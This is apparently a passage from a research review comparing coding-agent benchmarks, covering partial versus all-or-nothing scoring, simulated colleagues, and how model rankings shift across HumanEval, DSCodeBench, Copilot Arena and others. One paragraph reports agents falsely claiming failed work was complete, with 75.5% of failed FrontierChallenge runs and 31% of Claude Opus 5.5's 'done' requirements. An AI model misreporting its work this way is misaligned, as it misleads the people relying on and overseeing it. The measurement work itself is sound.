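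The pass mark is strict enough that one stray judgement can fail a submission. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also one of the two top-scoring models, judges some of the criteria three times, and the harness averages the results. The Apodex Team allows a shortfall of 0.1 points to absorb small differences between the three judgements. But if the judge rejects a yes-or-no criterion once out of three times, the submission loses a third of that criterion's points. If the criterion is worth more than 0.3 points, that loss alone is enough to fail the submission.

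Partial and complete scores also differ widely in software engineering. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) describes 101 assignments in 101 real code repositories. Each assignment places the agent in a simulated engineering organisation with 26 colleagues. The agent starts with a short handoff note and has to collect the requirements from colleagues and workplace records, resolve contradictions and write the code. Hidden tests then check the result.

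The two leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, passed about 63% of the target tests, which fail on the original code and should pass once the work is done. But they completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. GPT-6 Astra completed eight and Claude Opus 5.5 completed seven, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*. The reference solutions for these assignments add almost 3,000 lines of code across 60 files on average.

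Stripe, a payments company, found a similar gap when it tested agents on connecting software to its payment system. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports an average score of 78.1%, but 29.4% of runs passed every required check.

| Benchmark | Results for | Partial score | Complete | Rule for "complete" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argo-Bench | Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.5 points | 34.8% | At least 95 of 100 points |
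| FrontierChallenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.9 points | 20.6% | At least 99.9 of 100 points |
| SWE-CoWork | GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% of target tests | 7.9% | All tests pass |
| Stripe Evals | All runs | 78.1% | 29.4% | All required checks pass |

### Why the two kinds of score differ so much

Suppose an assignment has n equally important requirements, and an agent meets each one with probability p. Its average partial score is p. If the requirements are independent of each other, its chance of meeting all of them is

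pⁿ

If an agent meets each requirement independently with probability p = 0.63, and each assignment has six requirements, it completes 0.63⁶, or about 6%, of its assignments. The gap between the share of requirements met and the share of assignments completed widens as the number of requirements per assignment grows.

An experiment in SWE-CoWork shows that this equation is too simple. Xuan reports that giving GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, the complete requirements at the start raised their share of passed tests by about 16 points, but neither model completed any more assignments. For GPT-6 Astra, p would rise from 0.63 to 0.79, and the equation predicts that it would complete about 24% of the assignments.

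The remaining failures must therefore be spread across almost all the assignments. Perhaps most assignments contain at least one part that current agents can't do, however clear the requirements are. Or some tests may check for things that even the complete requirements don't mention, a common fault in SWE-bench Verified.

Complete scoring, which gives credit only when every test passes, is very sensitive to faulty tests. If 1% of tests wrongly reject correct code and an assignment has 100 independent tests, a perfect agent would pass all of them only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the time. Its partial score, the share of tests passed, would still average 99%. Designers who use complete scoring should therefore have other programmers solve some assignments from the same requirements and check whether correct solutions pass.

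Complete scores matter most to someone who wants to use the work without checking it. Partial scores are more relevant if a person will finish the job, but they can overstate how much time the agent saves, because the person first has to find out what is missing and the agent's account is unreliable. In FrontierChallenge, 75.5% of the failed runs in the Claude Code harness ended with the agent claiming that the work was complete. In SWE-CoWork, 31% of the requirements that Claude Opus 5.5 reported as done failed their tests.

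Neither kind of score shows how serious the missing part is. A missing axis label can count the same as a wrong conclusion under complete scoring, and a wrong conclusion may lower the score by only a few points under partial scoring. Designers could mark the requirements a deliverable must meet to be usable, and report how often agents meet all of them.

### How realistic are simulated colleagues?

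SWE-CoWork uses code from real projects but simulates the colleagues. Cornelißen reports that GPT-5.6 Terra plays all of them and notes that the paper does not test whether real colleagues would respond differently. Each simulated colleague has limited knowledge and follows rules about what to reveal, so every agent faces similar conditions. Real colleagues might volunteer a requirement that the agent forgot to ask about, misremember a decision or lose patience after many questions.

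The simulation does test whether a model can get requirements from colleagues, which a full specification makes unnecessary. Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions on a topic to the right person but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. One reason was that it often failed to follow up. Cornelißen reports that in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked Opus to wait, it never returned to the question. DeepSeek V4 Pro sent no messages in a typical run and learned about 2% of what its colleagues knew.

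These percentages could change with human colleagues, but the low completion rate probably isn't due to the colleagues being simulated. GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving completed no more assignments when they had all the requirements from the start than when they had to ask colleagues. More realistic colleagues would be unlikely to help them more than having all the requirements did.

Other designers base their simulated users on records of real ones. *SWE-Together* (2026) starts from recorded sessions in which users worked with coding agents. A simulated user pursues the original user's goals and steps in only under conditions taken from the recording. This keeps the requests close to what someone wanted, but a recording can't show how that user would have reacted to a different agent's mistakes. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) therefore generates new replies from the user's goals and criteria. It also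 cites research showing that simulated users built from real data can still differ from real users in how they interact and where they fail.

Benchmarks with simulated colleagues and all-or-nothing scoring don't always produce low scores. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tests agents on 56 simulated nine-hour workdays, each with 15 colleagues and a mix of routine duties and a larger project. An agent solves a workday only if it completes every required duty and does nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the workdays, while 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%. The work is office administration rather than large coding projects, so the scores can't be compared with those from SWE-CoWork.

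Researchers could test how much the simulation matters by having programmers play the colleagues in ten SWE-CoWork assignments. The programmers would have the same knowledge as the simulated colleagues but no script, and the researchers would compare how many requirements each agent obtains from each group. If the agents that do best with simulated colleagues also do best with people, the simulation is good enough for comparing agents, even if its percentages are inaccurate.

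## Does realism change which model comes out ahead?

Among the benchmarks covered so far, NaturalCodeBench provides the largest direct test of whether models rank differently on realistic tasks than on puzzles. Zhang and colleagues ranked 39 models on both HumanEval and their own tasks.

### HumanEval against real requests

Zhang and colleagues list each model's rank on both benchmarks and the difference between them. The squares of those differences add up to 815, so

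ρ = 1 − 6 × 815 / (39 × (39² − 1)) = 1 − 4,890 / 59,280 = 0.92

The published ranks put two models in 26th place on HumanEval, although their scores differ. This is a misprint, and CodeLlama-13B should be 27th. Three pairs of models also have tied scores. Correcting the misprint and giving tied models their average rank changes ρ by less than 0.003.

Of the 39 models, 21 move by two places or fewer. These seven move the most:

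| Model | HumanEval (rank) | NaturalCodeBench (rank) | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 65.2% (18) | 40.7% (8) | up 10 |
| ChatGLM-4 | 72.6% (12) | 43.9% (5) | up 7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71.9% (14) | 42.3% (7) | up 7 |
| Qwen-1.5-110B | 52.4% (24) | 32.2% (17) | up 7 |
| Phi-1.3B | 41.4% (28) | 1.2% (37) | down 9 |
| WizardCoder-34B | 73.2% (10) | 24.8% (20) | down 10 |
| Phi-2.7B | 53.7% (23) | 4.2% (33) | down 10 |

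Some of these moves are less dramatic than they look. Only two percentage points separate 10th place from 16th on HumanEval, so WizardCoder would have started in 16th if it had solved about four fewer tasks. GPT-3.5-turbo's rise depends on which HumanEval score is used. Liu and colleagues measured 73.2% for ChatGPT, possibly with a different version of the model. With that score, GPT-3.5-turbo would have started tied for 10th and risen about two places instead of ten.

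Phi-2.7B's fall is real, though. It solved about two more HumanEval tasks than Qwen-1.5-110B but scored 28 points lower on NaturalCodeBench, so anyone who chose between them by HumanEval score would have picked the much weaker model.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that some models had seen HumanEval tasks in training, that developers had tuned some too closely to HumanEval-style exercises, and that some follow instructions poorly. The tuning explanation fits Phi best, because its developers reported using many synthetic exercises that resemble HumanEval tasks. Leaked tasks alone don't predict which models fall in the ranking, since GPT-4 rose four places to first even though a quarter of HumanEval was reportedly in its training data. Poor instruction-following is also only a partial explanation, because StarCoder had no special training in following requests and still rose two places.

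NaturalCodeBench also differs from HumanEval in ways that have little to do with realism. Half of its tasks are in Java, and each score averages results from Chinese and English prompts. These differences could account for some of the smaller moves, but not for Phi-2.7B's result, since that model scored 3% to 5% in every combination of programming language and prompt language.

### Why close models change places more often

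The correlation of 0.92 is high largely because the models vary so widely, from GPT-4 to one that solved nothing on NaturalCodeBench. The correlation with HumanEval falls to 0.66 among the top 20 models on NaturalCodeBench and to 0.49 among the top ten. These lower correlations are more relevant to people choosing a model, since they usually choose between models of similar strength.

A lower correlation among similar models doesn't necessarily mean that the benchmarks measure different things. Every score contains some chance error from the selection of tasks. Let R be a benchmark's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between models. If the errors on two benchmarks are independent, then

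observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

On a benchmark with 100 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, then R = 20² / (20² + 5²), or 0.94. If the standard deviation is only 5 points, R falls to 0.5, and scores on two such benchmarks would have a correlation of 0.5 even if both measured the same ability.

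The formula applies to correlations between scores, but rank correlations behave in much the same way. A study of a few similar models can therefore find a low correlation whether or not realism matters.

### The same ten models on DS-1000 and DSCodeBench

DS-1000 and DSCodeBench are both realistic benchmarks, so comparing them shows how much the ranking depends on the kind of realism. These are the ranks of the ten models that Ouyang and colleagues ran on both, including the ranks from their preprint:

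| Model | DS-1000 | DSCodeBench, preprint | DSCodeBench, published |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 10 | 9 | 9 |

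For ten models, ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / 990. The table gives three correlations:

| Comparison | Σd² | ρ | Pairs in a different order (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 and published DSCodeBench | 16 | 0.90 | 5 |
| DS-1000 and preprint DSCodeBench | 38 | 0.77 | 8 |
| The two versions of DSCodeBench | 14 | 0.92 | 5 |

The revision that lengthened DSCodeBench's descriptions reordered as many pairs of models as switching from DS-1000 to the published DSCodeBench did. So moving from Stack Overflow questions to GitHub code has no clear effect on the ranking beyond what such a revision can cause.

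DeepSeek-Coder-33B contributes 9 of the 16 points in the first comparison's sum of squared rank differences (Σd²). Its DS-1000 score is probably too low because its answers did not suit the completion format. Without it, Σd² for the other nine models is 4, and ρ is 0.97 (1 − 24/720). If Qwen2.5-Coder-7B is also removed, since its 0.5% on DS-1000 is suspect too, the only pair that changes order is GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

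Even that change is doubtful. GPT-3.5-turbo leads Qwen by about 79 tasks on the published DSCodeBench, but about 62 of those 79 come from SciPy and Matplotlib, where technical faults or the image comparison may have distorted the scores. On the other eight libraries, it leads by about two percentage points. In the preprint, the two models were almost level, at 146.7 and 148.0 tasks.

With only ten models, these correlations are imprecise. A value of 0.90 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.6 to 0.98.

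### Does a good benchmark favour larger models?

Ouyang and colleagues argue that DSCodeBench is more trustworthy than DS-1000 because larger models consistently score higher on it. This assumes that larger models are better at data science, which a benchmark is supposed to test. A small model with better training data can outperform a larger one at data science, and a benchmark that correctly ranked it higher would count as less trustworthy by their standard.

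HumanEval passes the test easily, since its scores in Zhang and colleagues' results rise with model size in all nine open model families that include more than one size. Yet Ouyang and colleagues present it as a benchmark of small, simple tasks. Larger models also tend to memorise more of their training data, which can raise their scores without any improvement in coding ability.

DSCodeBench itself fails the test in some libraries. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B scores higher than the 32B version on the scikit-learn, Matplotlib, Seaborn and Keras tasks, but this does not show that the scikit-learn tasks are invalid.

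A surprising score for a larger model, such as DeepSeek-Coder-33B's on DS-1000, is still a good reason to check the evaluation harness for faults.

Ouyang and colleagues also report that scores vary less between runs on DSCodeBench than on DS-1000. The standard deviation across three runs averages 3.6 tasks, compared with 5.5. This makes small differences easier to detect, but a stable score can still be wrong. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score on DS-1000 was almost certainly far too low, even though its standard deviation was only 2.5 tasks.

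Better evidence of validity would come from outside the benchmark. Researchers could check whether a model's score predicts how often data scientists accept its code, as METR did with software maintainers.

### What developers choose while they work

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger differences between rankings. The team built a free extension for the popular code editor Visual Studio Code. It showed developers suggestions from two different models, one above the other, and developers pressed a key to accept the one they preferred. The team collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users on ten models.

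They turned the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength β. The chance that model i beats model j is

e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

A model whose strength is 0.4 higher than another's, for example, should win about 60% of their contests.

Chi and colleagues compared their ranking with those of three automatically graded benchmarks, LiveBench, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench, and found rank correlations between −0.15 and 0.10. Their ranking correlated more strongly with that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers, at 0.48 overall and 0.62 for coding questions alone.

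These figures are imprecise because each comparison covers only eight to ten models. With ten models, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation above 0.65 or below −0.65 about one time in 20. The correlations of 0.10 and 0.62 are not reliably different from zero or from each other.

Five of the ten models were also close together in the middle of the ranking, but shuffling those five at random would lower a perfect correlation only to about 0.88 on average. Models have to move between the top, middle and bottom groups to bring it near zero, though a few such moves are enough. If the bottom two models moved to the top and the other eight kept their order, the correlation would be 0.03.

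Chi and colleagues found that smaller models such as GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B tended to do better on the automatically graded benchmarks than with Copilot Arena's users. They attribute the low correlations between those benchmarks and their own ranking to the more realistic mix of tasks in their data, but their comparison with Chatbot Arena casts doubt on this. Chatbot Arena's ranking agreed best with theirs, and the two platforms both count people's votes but have very different tasks. Only 40% of Chatbot Arena's coding questions include any code, and only 2.6% ask the model to fill a gap in existing code, which was the main task in Copilot Arena.

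User preference is reasonable to measure, but a model can win more votes without writing more correct code. The median user took seven seconds to choose, which is enough to judge whether a suggestion looks useful but seldom enough to check how it handles rare inputs. A user may also prefer an almost correct suggestion that is easy to fix, even though it would fail a test.

The harness may have affected the ranking too. Many chat models were bad at filling gaps because they repeated existing code or used the wrong format. Chi and colleagues therefore let models repeat some of the surrounding code and then removed the overlap. On a separate set of gap-filling tasks, this raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 56.1% to 73.0% and Llama-3.1-70B from 7.4% to 49%. Some chat models may still have been at a disadvantage, but DeepSeek's relative position stayed about the same when the team used this method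 instead of the model's built-in one.

The most useful evidence in the study comes from splitting the votes by type of work, because the users, models and interface stay largely the same. Chi and colleagues counted how often one model's win rate against another changed by more than 16.6 points. The published counts list each pair twice, so the numbers below are half as large:

| Comparison | Pairs with a large change (of 45) |
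|---|---|
| Website and server code, or algorithm design | 14 |
| Long or short surrounding code | 8 |
| Filling a gap, or continuing from the end | 7 |
| Other languages, or Python | 3 |

Some of these changes are probably due to chance. Each pair of models received about 260 votes. Algorithm design made up 18% of the data, or about 46 votes per pair, which gives a win rate a margin of error of about 14 points. Even so, the type of work seems to affect the ranking much more than the programming language does. A Python benchmark may therefore be a fair guide for someone who writes Go, but it is riskier for someone who builds websites to rely on a benchmark of algorithm puzzles.

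### Real edits with automatic tests

The same research group later replaced the voting with tests. In *EDIT-Bench*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected code-editing requests from 458 users of another extension, then had programmers write tests for 109 of the requests. The requests are often as brief as "do not use R style, use python style", or just a pasted error message. The team translated the problems to make 540 tasks in five natural languages and ran 40 models on them.

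Chi and colleagues compared the results with three other leaderboards using Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Their figures are therefore not directly comparable with the rank correlations above. The last column gives the p-value implied by each correlation and the number of models.

| Leaderboard | Shared models | Correlation | Published p-value | Recalculated p-value |
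|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aider Polyglot (coding exercises) | 17 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| SWE-bench | 17 | 0.32 | 0.2 | 0.21 |
| Chatbot Arena, coding | 30 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.56 |

The p-value is the chance of a correlation at least this strong if the two sets of scores were unrelated. It comes from

t = r × √((n − 2) / (1 − r²))

For Chatbot Arena, r = 0.11 and n = 30 give t = 0.59, which is far too small for a p-value of 0.01. The published p-values of 0.06 and 0.01 would each require a correlation of about 0.46. Either those p-values or the correlations are wrong.

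If the correlations are right, none of them differs reliably from zero, but the rankings could still be related. With 17 models, a correlation of 0.24 is compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.65. The 540 tasks also contain only 109 different problems, so a model's score has a margin of error of up to 9 points, which lowers the measured correlation.

EDIT-Bench is therefore weak evidence that real editing requests change how models rank. The Chatbot Arena result is the most informative because it covers 30 models, and even there the upper end of the range is only about 0.45. Chatbot Arena votes look like a poor substitute for tests, at least for code edits.

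### The case for one general ability

The opposing view is that most differences between models come from a single general ability, and that realism mainly makes tasks harder. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out a statistical model of this kind. It places the capability of AI models and the difficulty of benchmarks on one scale. Scores rise roughly in a straight line with capability, except near the ends of the range. A common curve with this shape is

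score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is a positive number that sets how steeply scores rise with capability. Suppose a is 1, model A has a capability of 2 and model B has a capability of 1. On a puzzle suite with difficulty 0, they score 88% and 73%. On a realistic benchmark with difficulty 2, they score 50% and 27%. Both scores fall and the gap widens, but A stays ahead because, under this equation, changing the difficulty can't change which model scores higher.

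Considerable evidence supports this view. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for those in different categories. The correlations between HumanEval and NaturalCodeBench (0.92) and between DS-1000 and DSCodeBench (0.90) are higher than these medians. Epoch AI also combines 41 benchmarks into a single index of general capability.

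Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for further abilities using principal component analysis, which finds the few underlying scores that best reproduce a large table of results. It found one large component, a second that was borderline significant, and others consistent with noise. The author jokingly called the second one "Claudiness" and described it as being good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and maths. This suggests that if any kind of realism reorders models, it is more likely to be replacing single answers with agentic work than replacing invented functions with real ones.

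These correlations have the same weakness as the one for all 39 models in NaturalCodeBench. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* cautions that correlations are higher when the data span a long period, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. A single scale is therefore good for tracking progress but less useful for choosing between two models released in the same month.

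Even at the median rank correlation of 0.73, about one pair of models in four would change order if the scores are roughly normally distributed. Most of those pairs would already have had similar scores.

Researchers also disagree about how many abilities there are. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two studies from 2023: Burnell and colleagues found three abilities (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found one. The number depends partly on which tests and models are analysed. If most coding benchmarks leave out vague requests, for example, no analysis of their scores can find a separate ability to handle them.

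### When developers train for one benchmark

General ability is a good guide only if developers improve their models broadly. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models that other teams had trained further on recordings of agents fixing software issues like those in SWE-bench. They used 359 samples from Django, the project behind 46% of SWE-bench Verified. For each Django sample, a model had to write the body of a function, write its second half, or repair a broken one. They also used 341 recent LiveCodeBench tasks.

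The extra training raised scores on SWE-bench by 13 to 33 points. Across the seven models and the other four tests, scores fell in 18 cases and rose in 10 compared with the original models. Two of the models sometimes ignored the required answer format. Without those two, scores fell in 11 cases and rose in 9, mostly by small amounts, so the training neither helped nor clearly harmed other skills.

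The rankings changed far more than in any of the earlier comparisons. This table shows the four models that started from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, along with the original, with ranks in parentheses:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Django, second half of a function | Django, repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 40.2% (1) | 55.2% (4) | 40.1% (4) |
| Skywork-SWE | 38.0% (2) | 57.7% (3) | 41.8% (2) |
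| OpenHands LM 32B | 37.2% (3) | 48.8% (5) | 13.9% (5) |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | 34.4% (4) | 58.2% (2) | 40.7% (3) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.0% (5) | 60.2% (1) | 47.4% (1) |

The rank correlation with SWE-bench is −0.7 for completing functions and −0.5 for repairing them. There are only five models, and several are within a few points of each other, so the exact values mean little. But the original model was last on SWE-bench by 27 points and did at least as well as the others on both Django tests.

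SWE-bench is realistic, so realism doesn't protect a ranking against this kind of training. WizardCoder's and Phi's results on HumanEval may have a similar cause. If a developer concentrates on one benchmark, realistic or not, a model's score on it becomes a poor guide to other work.

Shibaev and colleagues also report that two models without this extra training ranked differently on different tasks. Qwen3-32B beat Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on SWE-bench by 23.0% to 7.0%, but lost on function completion by 43.5% to 60.2%. They call this suggestive rather than definitive, and conclude that benchmarks can separate weak models from strong ones but are unreliable for choosing between models of similar strength.

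### Benchmarks that share only a label

Two benchmarks can rank models differently because they test different skills under the same name. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) built a tool that searches more than 20 collections of benchmarks for tasks that fit a given use, such as "writing programs". They ranked eight models on the tasks it found and on a benchmark made for that use.

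They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the number of model pairs ranked in the same order minus the number ranked in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Small sets of tasks give noisier rankings, so they also drew samples of the same size from the dedicated benchmark and checked how well those reproduced its full ranking. The tasks they found gave almost the same ranking as the dedicated benchmark for some uses, but for others the agreement was much lower than sample size could explain, and some rankings were partly reversed.

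Model rankings for programming disagreed partly because HumanEval tasks differ from prompts about code in a practical setting, such as one about an algorithm that someone came up with in a job interview. The disagreement may reflect scoring as well as realism, because HumanEval runs the code, while other collections judge written answers against a list of criteria. Under those criteria, a model that explains algorithms well could rank higher without being better at programming.

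Diddee and colleagues also found very uneven coverage. For writing functions in Python, 87% of the tasks the tool found were relevant, compared with 10% for Go. If programming language has as small an effect elsewhere as it did in Copilot Arena, this gap may distort rankings less than the lack of tasks in an applied setting does.

### The missing experiment

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of realism. DS-1000 and DSCodeBench differ in source, description, libraries, tests and answer format, and Copilot Arena replaces tests with votes. Researchers would have to give the same models the same tasks and change one feature at a time to find out which feature changes the models' ranking.

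A few studies have done this for single features. The order of all ten models on DSCodeBench stays the same if an answer needs to pass only one test, and the reversals that EvalPlus found among close models disappear when each model gives many answers. Those results concern tests, though, and provide little evidence about more realistic descriptions or surroundings.

Chi and colleagues came closest with a small experiment on EDIT-Bench. They gave seven models the user's request and the code, then added the part of the code the user had highlighted, and finally added the cursor position.

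| Model | Request and code | With highlighted part | With highlighted part and cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.4% | 64.8% | 64.3% |
| o3-mini | 60.0% | 56.3% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 56.5% | 53.9% | 53.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 54.6% | 56.5% | 58.2% |
| GLM-4.6 | 53.0% | 56.5% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.6% | 53.0% | 56.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 51.5% | 54.3% | 52.8% |

With the same tasks and models, showing the models the highlighted code changed the ranking enough that it correlates at only 0.52 with the original. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed first throughout. The other six scored within 3.5 points of each other once they could see the highlighted code, so small changes were enough to reorder them. GLM-4.6 fell from joint second to last when it also received the cursor position, which is too large a drop to dismiss as a small change. The cursor position adds only two numbers to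 the prompt and should not make a model worse at programming, so a formatting problem is a possible cause.

A fuller experiment could start from the functions in DSCodeBench. For `contrastive_loss`, the versions might look like this:

| Feature | Plain version | More realistic version |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Every programming step | A short request that defines the loss |
| Supplied code | None | A failed attempt and its error message |
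| Data | Arrays ready to use | A file that the model has to load and inspect |
| Way of working | One answer | An agent that can run its code |
| Tests | Two | Two hundred, plus difficult cases chosen by hand |

If researchers changed the tests, they could regrade the existing answers instead of collecting new ones. The source of a task is harder to vary, since the same task can't come from both Stack Overflow and GitHub. Researchers would have to compare tasks from the two sources that are similar in length, library and difficulty.

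They should also run the plain version twice. If two runs of the plain version correlate at 0.95 and a short description lowers the correlation to 0.93, the description has little effect on the ranking. If the correlation falls to 0.70, the effect is large. They should include several models of similar strength, because those are most likely to change places.

For any two models A and B, the quantity of interest is how much the feature changes A's lead:

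(A's realistic score − B's realistic score) − (A's plain score − B's plain score)

If the feature doesn't change model A's lead, it has made the tasks harder or easier for both models equally. If each model's result switches between pass and fail on 20% of the tasks, independently of the other model, measuring the change in A's lead to within 5 points would take about 600 tasks.

The experiment would need 72,000 answers if it used 20 models, 600 tasks and six sets of answers (two plain runs and one for each of the first four features). Ouyang and colleagues collected 60,000 for their comparison of DS-1000 and DSCodeBench, although answers from agents would cost more.
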